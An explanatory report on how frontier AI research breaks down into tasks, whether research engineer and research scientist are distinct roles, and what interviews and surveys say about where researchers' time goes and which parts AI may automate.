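# Task inventories of frontier AI research, and the division between research engineers and research scientists

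## The work of building a frontier AI model, and why it is listed task by task

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day, usually a large language model, which is a neural network that reads and writes text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models, and each new one depends on research into training methods, data and computing systems. The people who do this research propose ideas, write code, prepare data, start experiments, monitor them for faults, interpret the results and debate what to try next. AI systems already do part of this work, and many forecasts about AI depend on how soon they could do the rest.

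To make or check such a forecast, it helps to know what "the rest" consists of. A task inventory lists the separate pieces of work that make up a job or a laboratory's research, describing each closely enough that someone could rate or measure it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from frontier companies, government and academia. It says that a discussion of automating AI research should start from a detailed picture of its activities, but that the field is too new and changing too quickly to have a widely accepted one.

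Developers build a language model in two broad phases, though real projects have more stages. In pre-training, the model starts with random values for its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Post-training then makes this base model useful by training it further on worked examples of good answers or by rewarding answers that score well. Evaluation means testing the model, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. The computing happens on a cluster, a large group of linked machines with graphics processors (GPUs). A run is one execution of a training, evaluation or experiment job on a cluster.

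### One change, from idea to adoption

The big companies publish little about their day-to-day research, so the fullest public accounts come from developers who release their models openly. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, documented its model SmolLM3 at length. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and was pre-trained on 11 trillion tokens. Frontier companies probably follow similar steps, though their budgets are much larger.

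One of the changes in SmolLM3 was to attention, the operation a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In the standard design, multi-head attention, each layer runs many attention "heads" side by side, and each head keeps its own record of every earlier token, so longer texts take more memory. Grouped-query attention makes several heads share one record. A layer with 16 heads in 4 groups stores 4 records per token instead of 16, which cuts the memory for these records to a quarter. The concern is that sharing records could make the model worse.

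Somebody has to decide whether this idea is worth testing. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) lists the other things a team could alter: positional encodings, activation functions, optimisers, normalisation schemes and the layout of the network. These interact, and no team has the time or computing power to try every combination. Intuition can also mislead. Adding a large archive of scientific papers, which looks like ideal training data, can make small models worse, apparently because the papers are so specialised and uniform in style.

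So the team runs a small experiment, which researchers call an ablation. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes the one for attention. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, less than 1% of the final model's training data, and found that grouped-query attention matched the older method while needing much less memory for those stored records. A comparison like this is only informative if nothing else differs between the two models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) applies the same rule to a series of test models small enough not to need a cluster, each of which adds exactly one mechanism to the model before it. Comparing models that companies have already released would not isolate the effect of attention, because those models also differ in data, size and training budget.

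Hugging Face considers a change "derisked", and so good enough to adopt, when tests show that it either improves the capabilities the team cares about or brings another real benefit, such as speed, memory or stability, without hurting performance beyond an acceptable limit. Grouped-query attention passed on the second ground because it made the model cheaper to run and no worse. A person still has to choose which capabilities matter and set the acceptable limit. A change that passes becomes part of the new baseline, which the team uses to test the next idea.

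The scaled-up run comes next and involves a different sort of work. SmolLM3's training kept slowing down, and the team traced this to a data-loading program whose index kept growing. They replaced it with an older, proven one. A worse problem appeared after 1 trillion tokens, when the model was scoring below expectations. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a reader's summary of Hugging Face's account, gives the cause. The software split the model's layers across several processors, and every processor had started from the same random seed when each should have had its own. The team fixed this by adding the processor's number to the seed, but they couldn't use the training already done and restarted the whole run.

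That bug had nothing to do with the new attention method, but no one could have known this from a disappointing score alone. The team had to know roughly what scores to expect, notice that these were too low, search for the cause, change the code, and decide to throw away about a tenth of the planned training. The code change was tiny, so counting lines written would miss most of the work.

The results of the final step, evaluation, are harder to interpret at a larger scale. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes a 30-billion-parameter model that a new team pre-trained on 11.8 trillion tokens over three months. The team first made two pilot runs, which they stopped at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. When they compared all three runs at 1 trillion tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.78 for the first pilot, 51.96 for the second and 56.83 for the main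 run. The team had changed the data and the training recipe together, so this clear gain can't be attributed to any one change. A full run took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and the team could do only one. Most hypotheses about what helped will therefore never be tested in isolation at full length.

The team's real goal was a base model that would improve a great deal in post-training, not a high benchmark average. A team can raise the current score in ways that leave less room for later improvement, for example by mixing post-training examples into the data too early. Whether to keep a change after a big run is therefore partly a judgement, informed by the small experiments and by whatever the team learned from the run itself.

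AI agents did some of this work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor and a terminal. The model in *No Second Run* is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Training goes badly if some sub-networks get far too many tokens. Agents scanning the training records of the second pilot found severe, lasting imbalances of this kind in layers 15 and 18, although the average over all layers looked normal. By the team's own account, agents and staff resolved five faults of this general type, spanning software, data and training settings, in about a month. No comparison team worked without agents, so the account gives little idea of how much time the agents saved. It does show that "debugging" is too broad a heading, because finding an odd pattern in thousands of measurements and deciding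 what to do about it are different tasks, and AI may be good at one well before the other.

### How economists divide up jobs

For a couple of decades, economists studying automation have treated an occupation as a bundle of tasks and looked at who or what performs each one, because machines rarely take over a whole occupation at once. Airport kiosks print boarding passes, for instance, and gate staff spend more of their day rebooking passengers who have missed a connection. In the model Freund and Mann (2025) present in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, automation changes how much each remaining task matters within an occupation, so workers gain or lose pay depending on which tasks they are good at.

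To apply the method, economists need to know what people in each occupation do. In the United States the standard source is the Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, a free public database that the Department of Labor sponsors. It has profiles of more than 900 occupations and over 19,000 task statements, or roughly twenty per occupation. Researchers have used it to estimate how many American workers' jobs language models could affect, and to classify how people use AI.

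O*NET's closest match to a researcher at a frontier AI company is probably *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, an occupation with about 40,300 workers in 2024. The profile lists 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software." Several others are administrative, such as approving budgets and taking part in staffing decisions. None of the 15 mentions training a model. The profile also lists PyTorch, a software library for building and training neural networks, but under database query software.

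In the SmolLM3 episode, choosing to test grouped-query attention, correcting the random seed, and deciding to scrap a trillion tokens of training all fall under one statement in that list, analysing a problem to develop a solution involving software. If an AI system could correct the seed but not make the other two decisions, no rating of that statement would show the difference.

The database's main problem is probably its breadth, not its age. The Department's contractors revise it every quarter, and O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) records updates to 218 occupations in the August 2026 release. But a database that also has to cover plumbers, lawyers and astronomers can't devote hundreds of lines to a small and new kind of work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, makes this argument in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) and offers a list of more than sixty tasks for frontier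 AI research alone.

A simple outline of research stages does not solve the problem either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing results. This is a sensible introduction for a newcomer, but it puts writing code, debugging it and collecting datasets all under "designing experiments", and AI systems may not become good at those tasks at the same time.

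### What a finer list is for

The most immediate use of a task list is in reading benchmark results, because it helps a reader see which parts of the job a higher score doesn't cover. A higher score on a coding benchmark may matter a lot for implementing an ablation and very little for choosing which ablation to run. Chan and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and have little to do with generating and ranking research ideas. Toner and colleagues found the same imbalance when they arranged the work by apparent difficulty. In January 2026 they knew of several benchmarks for engineering, a few for conducting experiments, and none for coming up with ideas or setting a research direction.

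Forecasters also need a better measure to extrapolate. Some extend the growth of computing power and estimate when it will be enough for an automated researcher but, as Epoch AI objects, there is no principled way to say how much computing power equals a top scientist. Others extend the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete at a given rate of success. This is closer to measuring research ability than computing power is, but the test tasks are much tidier than the job, in which a person may have to coordinate five projects in a million lines of code with no clear standard of success. With a task list, forecasters could instead track the fraction of tasks that AI does, or survey researchers on how much faster they work at each one with AI.

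Epoch AI acknowledges that a list of what people do now may be a poor guide to what AI systems will need to do, since automated research could look nothing like the work of a human laboratory. Someone also has to find out how well AI performs each task, because the list alone doesn't measure that.

Even an imperfect list would make the milestones in forecasts easier to compare. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. By then, a system might write, run and repair all the code for every experiment while people still choose the experiments and interpret the results. It would count as an automated coder, a milestone that covers all the coding work in an AI company's research, but not as an automated AI researcher in the usual sense, which also includes choosing, designing and judging research. Two forecasters with different tasks in mind could therefore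 give dates years apart even if they agreed about everything else.

This leaves three questions. What are the tasks, and how much of researchers' time does each take? Do they divide into two jobs, matching the titles "research engineer" and "research scientist"? If so, will AI take over the engineer's job first and the scientist's judgement later, as many forecasters assume?

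## What separates a research engineer from a research scientist

Roughly, a research engineer builds, runs and debugs the code and systems that research needs, and a research scientist chooses questions, designs experiments and judges results. Whether the two titles describe different work matters because several forecasting milestones use them. The companies' job postings and careers pages are an obvious source, but because they are advertisements, they show what a company wants applicants to expect, which may not match how the people it hires spend their time.

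### What the laboratories ask for

Google DeepMind recently advertised for both a research engineer and a research scientist to work on AI systems that forecast future events. *Research Engineer, Strategic Bets, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, plus two years in industry. The engineer will turn research hypotheses into working experiments and build the platforms that test the forecasts. *Research Scientist, Strategic Bets, DeepMind* requires a PhD or equivalent experience, and the scientist will design new methods of reasoning and report the findings. The company divides the work similarly in *Research Engineer, Multi Agent Learning, DeepMind* (2026), where the engineer works with scientists to turn their hypotheses into reliable code.

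Other postings distinguish the two titles less clearly. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Response Quality/Hermes* gives one list of duties for both, including defining research questions and processing data at scale. The only stated difference is that a scientist needs a PhD, while an MSc is enough for an engineer. In *Research Scientist, Agent Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), the company asks for a bachelor's or master's degree and is "open to both" titles, although the person it hires will lead research from the first hypothesis onwards.

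Other scientist jobs have stricter requirements. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Language, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least one paper submitted for publication, and *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026) requires two years of leading a research agenda. Base pay is nearly the same in two of the company's postings, at $147,000 to $210,000 in *Research Engineer, Gemini Large Scale Pretraining, DeepMind* (2026) and $147,000 to $211,000 in *Research Scientist, World Models, DeepMind* (2026).

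*The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) says that Meta tends to use the title "research scientist" even for jobs with a lot of engineering. The evidence is thin, coming mainly from a blog post by one new hire who had essentially a software engineer's interview and expected mostly to write internal software. That job was in a systems and infrastructure track, which is likely to involve more engineering than usual, and the new hire wrote that the balance between research and engineering depends on the team.

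OpenAI often advertises the two jobs together. In its posting for *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training*, people with either title own a research agenda and also debug code. *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, a posting for a team that works on automating OpenAI's research, extends the same arrangement to a third title. Neither posting names a degree. OpenAI has also advertised the jobs separately, as *Research Scientist, PhD* and *Research Engineer* (2026).

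OpenAI and Anthropic both have a reputation for giving all technical employees the single title "member of technical staff". Anthropic confirmed in *Join the team making AI safe*, a 2025 version of its careers page, that its research and engineering hires share the title. It dropped that sentence from a newer version, *Shape how AI meets the world*, but still tells applicants that its engineers do lots of research and its researchers do lots of engineering. It also advertises jobs under ordinary titles, such as *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*. OpenAI's practice is harder to confirm. OpenAI lists a recruiter on its forum as "Member of People Staff", which fits the pattern, but its research postings use ordinary titles.

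Hiring tests also overlap considerably. *Applying for technical roles*, an older account by Behbahani, Parkyn and Rosca, describes interviews at DeepMind. Behbahani, a scientist, took a quiz on mathematics, statistics, computer science and machine learning, followed by a coding interview and a talk on her own research. Rosca, an engineer, describes a fairly even split between coding and research skills and mentions no talk. Anthropic runs live coding interviews in which candidates write, run and debug programs and may look things up. OpenAI recruited a group of early-career hires in 2026 under both titles in *Research Scientist / Research Engineer*, and looked for ability in contest results, past research or independent projects.

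### Three ways to draw the line

Since job titles don't settle the matter, one could sort the work by activity, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) does. It divides building a frontier model into engineering, which means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. By this criterion, people do an engineer's work while they write, run or repair code and systems, and a scientist's work while they form hypotheses, design experiments or interpret results. The criterion is fairly easy to apply, but it puts fixing a typo and redesigning a cluster's software in the same category.

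Another way to separate the two roles is by how much of the work someone else has specified in advance. Anthropic describes how assignments change as its employees gain experience. Early on, they are told which fault to fix, such as an export button that doesn't work. Later they get only a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, such as what the team should build next quarter.

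The specification criterion divides this ladder by who sets the goal. Engineers work toward goals set by someone else, whether or not the method is also set for them, while scientists choose their own goals. One could put the line a rung lower and count everyone who designs their own approach as a scientist. The higher line fits Anthropic's experience with its AI model, Claude, somewhat better, because Claude does well when people set the goal, but the company still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose, in engineering as well as research. An odd consequence of the higher line is that a senior engineer who decides what to build next quarter counts as a scientist.

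Dividing the roles by activity or by specification can give different answers for an entire project. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, then designed and ran every experiment. All of this is a scientist's work by activity, but an engineer's by specification, because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents scored far higher on the rubric than two human researchers who had spent about a week on the problem, although the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

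Under the accountability criterion, someone does a scientist's work if they have to defend a claim about what the results show and withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong. An engineer has the narrower responsibility of making sure the code works correctly, quickly and reliably. Google DeepMind comes close to this criterion in *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning*, which expects its scientists to "own results end-to-end". By this criterion, an Anthropic engineer who is the first author of a paper would usually count as a scientist for that paper.

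Accountability has a drawback as a criterion for measuring automation, because it is an arrangement between people. If an AI system did all the reasoning behind a conclusion and a person signed it, the criterion would still credit that person with the scientist's work.

### Four hard cases

Four common pieces of laboratory work show how far the criteria diverge. Where a classification depends on the circumstances, the table gives the condition.

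| Case | Activity | Specification | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a fast GPU kernel | Engineer | Scientist only if the author picked the problem | Engineer |
| Designing an evaluation | Scientist | Engineer, if someone else decides what to measure | Scientist |
| Curating training data | Both | Engineer, if someone else sets the target | Scientist, if the curator vouches for the effect |
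| Debugging code that runs but gives wrong results | Engineer | Scientist until someone suspects a bug | Scientist |

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. Its speed can determine whether a new architecture (the layout of a network) is worth using. Suppose a new architecture needs 20% fewer tokens than the old one to reach a given score, but processes tokens at half the speed. It then takes 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as many GPU-hours as the old one to reach that score, so the team would probably drop the idea. If someone then writes a kernel that brings the speed up to 95% of the old design's, the ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.95, or about 0.84, and the same architecture now saves computing time.

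Writing the kernel is engineering by activity, and Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Deployment Performance, Robotics, DeepMind* is roughly this kind of job. It is also engineering by accountability, because the kernel's author vouches for its speed and correct output, while someone else claims that the architecture is better. Whether it is engineering by specification depends on how the work began. If a colleague asked for a faster kernel, the goal was fixed. Anthropic gives each new model a test with this kind of fixed goal, in which it must speed up the code that trains a small AI model while still passing the same correctness checks. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

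But the kernel's author may instead have noticed that a family of architectures looked bad only because nobody had written a decent kernel for it. Noticing this is a way of choosing the goal, which may well be worth more than the code and takes knowledge of both engineering and research. Piskala quotes a research engineer on a similar choice, about machines that train a model together and lose time exchanging updates. One remedy is to speed up the exchange, and another is to update less often and correct for this mathematically. Someone told to speed up the exchange might never consider the second.

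Designing an evaluation is designing an experiment, so it is a scientist's job if the roles are divided by activity. It is also a scientist's job if they are divided by what each person is accountable for. Suppose a model scores 80% on a coding test because the answers were in its training data. The testing software worked and the score was correct, but the claim that it measured coding ability was false, and the designer has to answer for that claim. If the roles are instead divided by how much of the work is specified in advance, the same job is an engineer's when a manager has already decided which ability to test.

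The laboratories assign evaluation design to both scientists and engineers. Google DeepMind wants its reinforcement learning scientists to design evaluations that "answer real questions and change minds". Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* leads the design of its evaluation platform. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* joins a team that defines what the next generation of agents should be able to do, which is work near the top of Anthropic's ladder.

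Curating training data involves both writing filters and guessing which text will help, so dividing the jobs by activity places it in both. The guess can easily be wrong, as with the archive of scientific papers that made small models worse. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, GenMedia* lists dataset curation as part of the engineer's job, while its *Research Scientist, Human Data, Robotics, DeepMind* (2026) lists experience in dataset design as a preferred qualification. In the company's scientist job on autonomous agents, the scientist designs the data collection with support from research engineers.

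By specification, the curator is an engineer if the instruction was to raise the mathematics score without lowering the others. Accountability depends on what the curator delivers. A curator who delivers clean files is responsible only for the files, but one who claims that the new mixture makes a better model has taken on a scientist's responsibility and needs an ablation to support the claim.

The last case is perhaps the most awkward. A crash produces an error message, but when a program runs normally and gives wrong results, someone first has to doubt the results, as the SmolLM3 team did with its low scores. Until then, nobody could have assigned the task of fixing the random seed. Ranked by how fully it is specified, the work therefore starts at the top of the ladder, with a person deciding that a disappointing number deserves investigation. Once the team suspects a bug, it has a goal,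 and an engineer can do the rest.

If the roles are divided by activity, all of debugging belongs to the engineer because it ends in a code change, even though finding the cause means forming and testing hypotheses. Dividing them by accountability gives debugging to the scientist, who can't defend a conclusion without ruling out a bug. This matters most when a bug makes a new idea look good. A team will usually investigate a score that is too low, but only the person who will have to retract the claim has a reason to look for an error in a good result.

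Anthropic's account treats debugging as both coding and research. In one of its examples of Claude's coding, a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours by trying one setting after another. That work would normally take two to three days. Later, in discussing research, Anthropic gives working out "why a training run kept crashing" as an example of an open-ended investigation.

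### Whether the split is only a convention

The two titles are arguably mostly a hiring convention. Sometimes only a degree separates them, and even then companies often accept practical experience instead. Rosca cites AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, as an example of a project led by research engineers. Anthropic reports that all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first authors, and it wrote in 2025 that large models had dissolved the boundary between engineering and research. Piskala, who considers a wider set of employers, similarly describes the roles as a continuum and says the main difference between scientists and engineers is bureaucracy or experience.

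These are mostly statements by employers that want to hire engineers, who may find a job more attractive if it includes research. Piskala acknowledges that public postings can be aspirational.

On the same page where it declared the boundary gone, Anthropic also described its candidates as "strongly bimodal in both engineering and research experience", meaning that most had either a lot of each kind of experience or little, with few in between. It tailored its interviews to this and advised people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they would perform much better. This is probably the best evidence for a real difference, since it goes against the page's message and is based on what the company saw in its interviews. Piskala's own comparison of the roles also supports a difference. Designing and analysing experiments is a core duty for scientists, whereas engineers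 do it with the team. Engineers need extensive skill in making code fast, while scientists need only the basics.

However, the Anthropic observation is about applicants. Universities and software companies train people differently, so one would expect two clusters at the interview stage even if the jobs were identical. Finding out whether the clusters persist after a few years in the same team would require comparing how well engineers and scientists perform the same tasks, which job postings don't include.

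The difference in skill therefore seems real when people are hired, but a job title is a weak guide to what a person then does. Specification is probably the most useful of the three criteria for a task inventory, because it applies within both engineering and research. Using it requires recording how much of each problem is specified in advance. "Debug a training run" could mean correcting a line that a colleague has pointed out, finding the cause of a known fault, or realising that a result everyone likes is wrong. Someone who predicts that AI will take over the engineer's job would need to say which of these they mean.

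## What researchers say their time goes on

Job postings don't show how the people hired will spend their working weeks. In 2024, Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each, and Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, reports the results. The participants described their daily work, predicted which parts AI would take over within five years, and judged what it would mean if AI could pass two particular tests. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, funded the work.

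Three of the eight researchers worked at a large company's AI laboratory or had recently done so. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Half had helped develop large language models, either at a frontier company or on a leading open model. Six mainly did research themselves and two mainly managed others. The group covers a reasonable range of AI research but includes very few people who had worked at a frontier company.

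### The loop they described

Participants said that a researcher forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment, runs it, analyses the results and starts again. Chan and colleagues took their four-stage outline from this study. Owen divides the stages into eight tasks and uses the participants' comments to rate how easily AI could take over each.

| Stage | Task | Example | Ease of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
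| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning | Turning an idea into planned experiments | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering | Writing a first version of a new architecture | Easier |
| Designing experiments | Performance engineering | Making existing code use less memory | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Reproducing an error and finding its cause | Easier |
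| Running experiments | Organising distributed training | Allocating a cluster's processors to jobs | Unclear |
| Running experiments | Monitoring runs | Checking logs for signs of a fault | Easier |
| Analysing results | Analysing results | Deciding whether results support the hypothesis | Harder |

The loop can also repeat within a single step. For example, someone building a prototype may get an odd result, form a hypothesis about the cause and design a small experiment to check it.

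Only two participants described organising runs as separate from monitoring them, but both found organising them to be substantial work. One kept a large spreadsheet of planned training jobs and had to consult the documentation for the cluster's scheduling software to submit them. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them. Frontier companies run very large experiments, so they probably do more of this work than the interviews suggest. Six participants also talked about communication and seven about studying other people's work, neither of which appears in the loop.

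Six of the eight participants stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses. One said that an uninteresting choice of topic affects everything that follows. Owen concludes from their descriptions that this thinking takes little separate time. All eight said that engineering and debugging were important and could take a lot of time. Owen did not count anyone's hours, and acknowledges that planning time is hard to specify because people also plan while designing experiments and reading.

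The two published versions of the study differ on how much engineering senior staff do. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), the web summary, describes engineering and debugging as core to the work "in all cases", even as people took on more planning and management. The full report says "in most cases" and adds that senior participants spent less time on engineering as they moved into managing others. The full report's wording seems safer, and it fits one participant's remark that people in AI who don't do engineering almost always manage those who do.

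### Two sample tasks

Owen then showed participants two tests for AI agents. In the first, the agent has to replace an existing model's attention with sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. It then has to train the model a little further and measure its performance. In the second test, the agent has to fix a concurrency bug in CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. A GPU can work through several queues of operations at once, and this kind of bug can occur when an operation in one queue reads data that another queue has not finished writing.

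Participants estimated how much of their time AI would save if it could do tasks like these. For running well-defined experiments such as the first task, one answered "60% of my time" and another "hours or days in a multi-month project". Five of the eight gave broadly higher estimates and three gave lower ones. Part of the gap probably reflects different jobs, because the participant who answered 60% had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. The other may also have interpreted the question more narrowly, since they objected that this particular piece of coding was not very complex.

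Six participants expected a meaningful acceleration in debugging, but most were reluctant to put a number on it. The one who gave a figure said that debugging was probably 70% of the time spent coding "if everything after the time it doesn't work counts", which would be 35% of the week for someone who codes for half of it. Three participants warned that bugs with an explicit error message may be much easier than bugs without one. The participant who had answered "hours or days" thought that help with bugs that give no error message would be far more useful.

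The eight participants differed on what they expected from AI in the five years to August 2029. Two expected it to help with routine coding but have little effect on research. Four expected steadily better assistants and few fully automated tasks. The other two expected agents to implement code and experiments from plain-language descriptions. Most stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions. Unlike the others, the two who expected little effect on research also doubted that an agent able to pass the tests would speed up research much.

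They named five obstacles to automation:

- Four participants mentioned reliability. If an agent reports that a new architecture failed, a researcher can't tell whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake, and checking may take as long as the agent saved.
- Four mentioned open-ended planning, as when someone tells an agent only to raise a score from 75% to 80%.
- Three mentioned long-context reasoning. A model may accept an entire codebase as input and still make poor use of it.
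- Two mentioned deep reasoning, such as finding a way to organise GPU code that suits both the researcher and the hardware.
- Two mentioned novelty. Some training methods work only on very large models, so there are few earlier examples to learn from.

Half of those who named reliability or planning expected AI to improve substantially on it within five years, as did one of the three who named long context. Nobody predicted this for deep reasoning or novelty. Some participants also raised practical objections. Three thought agents might need too much computing power, and two said researchers have to know the details of an implementation to understand its results.

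### If labour were abundant

In March 2024, Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a more hypothetical case. Forethought, a research organisation, published the interviews as *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The researchers imagined that 30 AI copies replaced each employee. The copies had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, so the company's mental labour grew 900-fold while its computing power for experiments grew only at the usual rate.

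The researchers picked a past project that had taken at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone with 3, 10 and 30 years of general progress, and then with specific improvements, such as experiments without bugs. Most said the main bottleneck was the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queuing for computing power. Small experiments are usually limited instead by the time needed to write the code.

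The answers about bugs also give a rough idea of how much time bugs take. If removing all bugs would make the experimental part of a project *s* times as fast, bugs took up 1 − 1/*s* of its duration. The third column below applies this formula to the researchers' estimates.

| Researcher | Speed with no bugs | Implied share of time lost to bugs | Speed with better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
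| 1 | 30% faster | 23% | 15% faster |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times | 33–50% | A smaller gain than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times | 50–80% | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | 50–80% | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | 5% faster | 5% | 10–15% faster |

A range of 5% to 80% among five people is too wide to average. Some of the spread may come from the word "bug", which can cover an experiment that runs correctly but is designed to answer a misguided question. By that definition, avoiding bugs partly depends on research judgement. Two of the five expected better design to help about as much as bug-free code, or more, although people in Owen's interviews seemed to spend far less time on planning than on debugging.

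The estimates for whole projects varied just as much. Researcher 1 thought the project would have gone 50% faster, and researcher 4 said ten times as fast. Suppose a share *w* of the project was waiting, which faster thought doesn't shorten, and the rest would take a thirtieth of the time. For researcher 1, *w* + (1 − *w*)/30 = 1/1.5, so *w* is about 66%. For researcher 4, it is about 7%. The calculation ignores the extra copies and any gain from choosing better experiments, but it suggests that the two were thinking of very different projects.

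Owen asked how researchers spend their hours, while Forethought asked mostly how long projects take, and researchers can do other things during much of that time. Forethought's sample of five was smaller but closer to the frontier companies. Its interviewers found all the participants through their own professional networks, and they consider the participants' views most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

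### What Anthropic's staff hand over

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when coding agents were already in regular use. It also interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of staff sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent.

Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude, reported by 55% of respondents, followed by understanding existing code (42%) and implementing new features (37%). Respondents used Claude less often for high-level design and planning, which Anthropic thinks people tended to do themselves. They also used it less often for data science and front-end development (building what users see on screen), probably because fewer people do that work.

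In the interviews, people said they delegated work to Claude when it was easy to check, self-contained, boring, or low in stakes, such as throwaway research code. They kept high-level thinking and design decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. They also often kept tiny jobs, because explaining a ten-minute task to Claude could take longer than doing it. Many expected this division to change. It seems to have been changing already, since design and planning rose from 1.0% of recorded sessions in February 2025 to 9.9% in August.

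On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Some may have taken that phrase to mean work that needs no checks, and others work that needs only light ones. Respondents also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude, including extra experiments and small tools, would not otherwise have been done, so a measure of hours saved would leave it out.

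The survey is weaker evidence about where time goes. Its questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, lists eleven activities, nearly all of them kinds of coding, and has no entry for running experiments or interpreting results. It asks how often people use Claude for each activity and whether Claude raises or lowers the time they spend on it, but not how many hours the activity takes, so someone who debugs with Claude for five minutes every day counts as a daily user. It also asks whether a person's role is mostly research or mostly engineering, but the published results are broken down by team.

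Even so, several of the expectations from 2024 are now out of date. One of Owen's pessimists called a productivity gain of 20–50% from coding assistants very optimistic. A year later, Anthropic staff estimated their own gains at the top of that range on average, and 14% of respondents said their productivity had more than doubled. Chan and colleagues note that by early 2026 Anthropic's chief executive was saying that some of the strongest engineers he knew had handed almost all their coding over to AI.

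Six of Owen's eight participants expected AI mostly to assist researchers until 2029. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. That is close to what the two optimists predicted for 2029. All eight participants expected automation to concentrate on implementation over those five years, but the Claude agents that studied how to supervise stronger models in 2026 also proposed their own hypotheses, on a problem that people had chosen.

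The finding that coding takes up most of researchers' time may also be out of date. One person at Anthropic estimated that at least 70% of their work had become reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. Others spent longer on some tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did. If this is typical, engineering could still fill much of the week even after AI writes most of the code.

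### How far to trust the answers

The samples are small, and none is random. Even if Owen had picked the eight at random, five out of eight would be consistent with anything from about 25% to 91% of all researchers, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's sample is larger but partly self-selected. About half of the responses came from open invitations on internal message channels, and the rest from messages to 207 people, of whom 31% replied. The answers weren't anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that employees may have overstated the benefits of their employer's product.

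*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on a larger set of interviews, with 25 people in August and September 2025, but they were mainly about risks and the path to automation. It lists all 11 participants who worked at frontier companies, or used to, as research scientists, so it leaves out the engineers whose hours matter most here.

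Memory is another weakness. In METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, and overestimated how much it helped them. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but there's no obvious reason people would have become better at judging their own time. A survey can reduce the problem by asking about a short, recent period. *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of software developers, asked for the hours they spent on each activity in the previous workweek, while Anthropic's staff had to recall how they worked twelve months earlier.

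The overlap between planning and doing is harder to fix with a better question. A researcher might plan for one hour of a ten-hour day and spend six hours writing an experiment, including two deciding which variant to try. Even with a perfect memory of the day, the researcher could say that planning took 10% of it, counting those two hours as coding, or 30%, counting them as planning.

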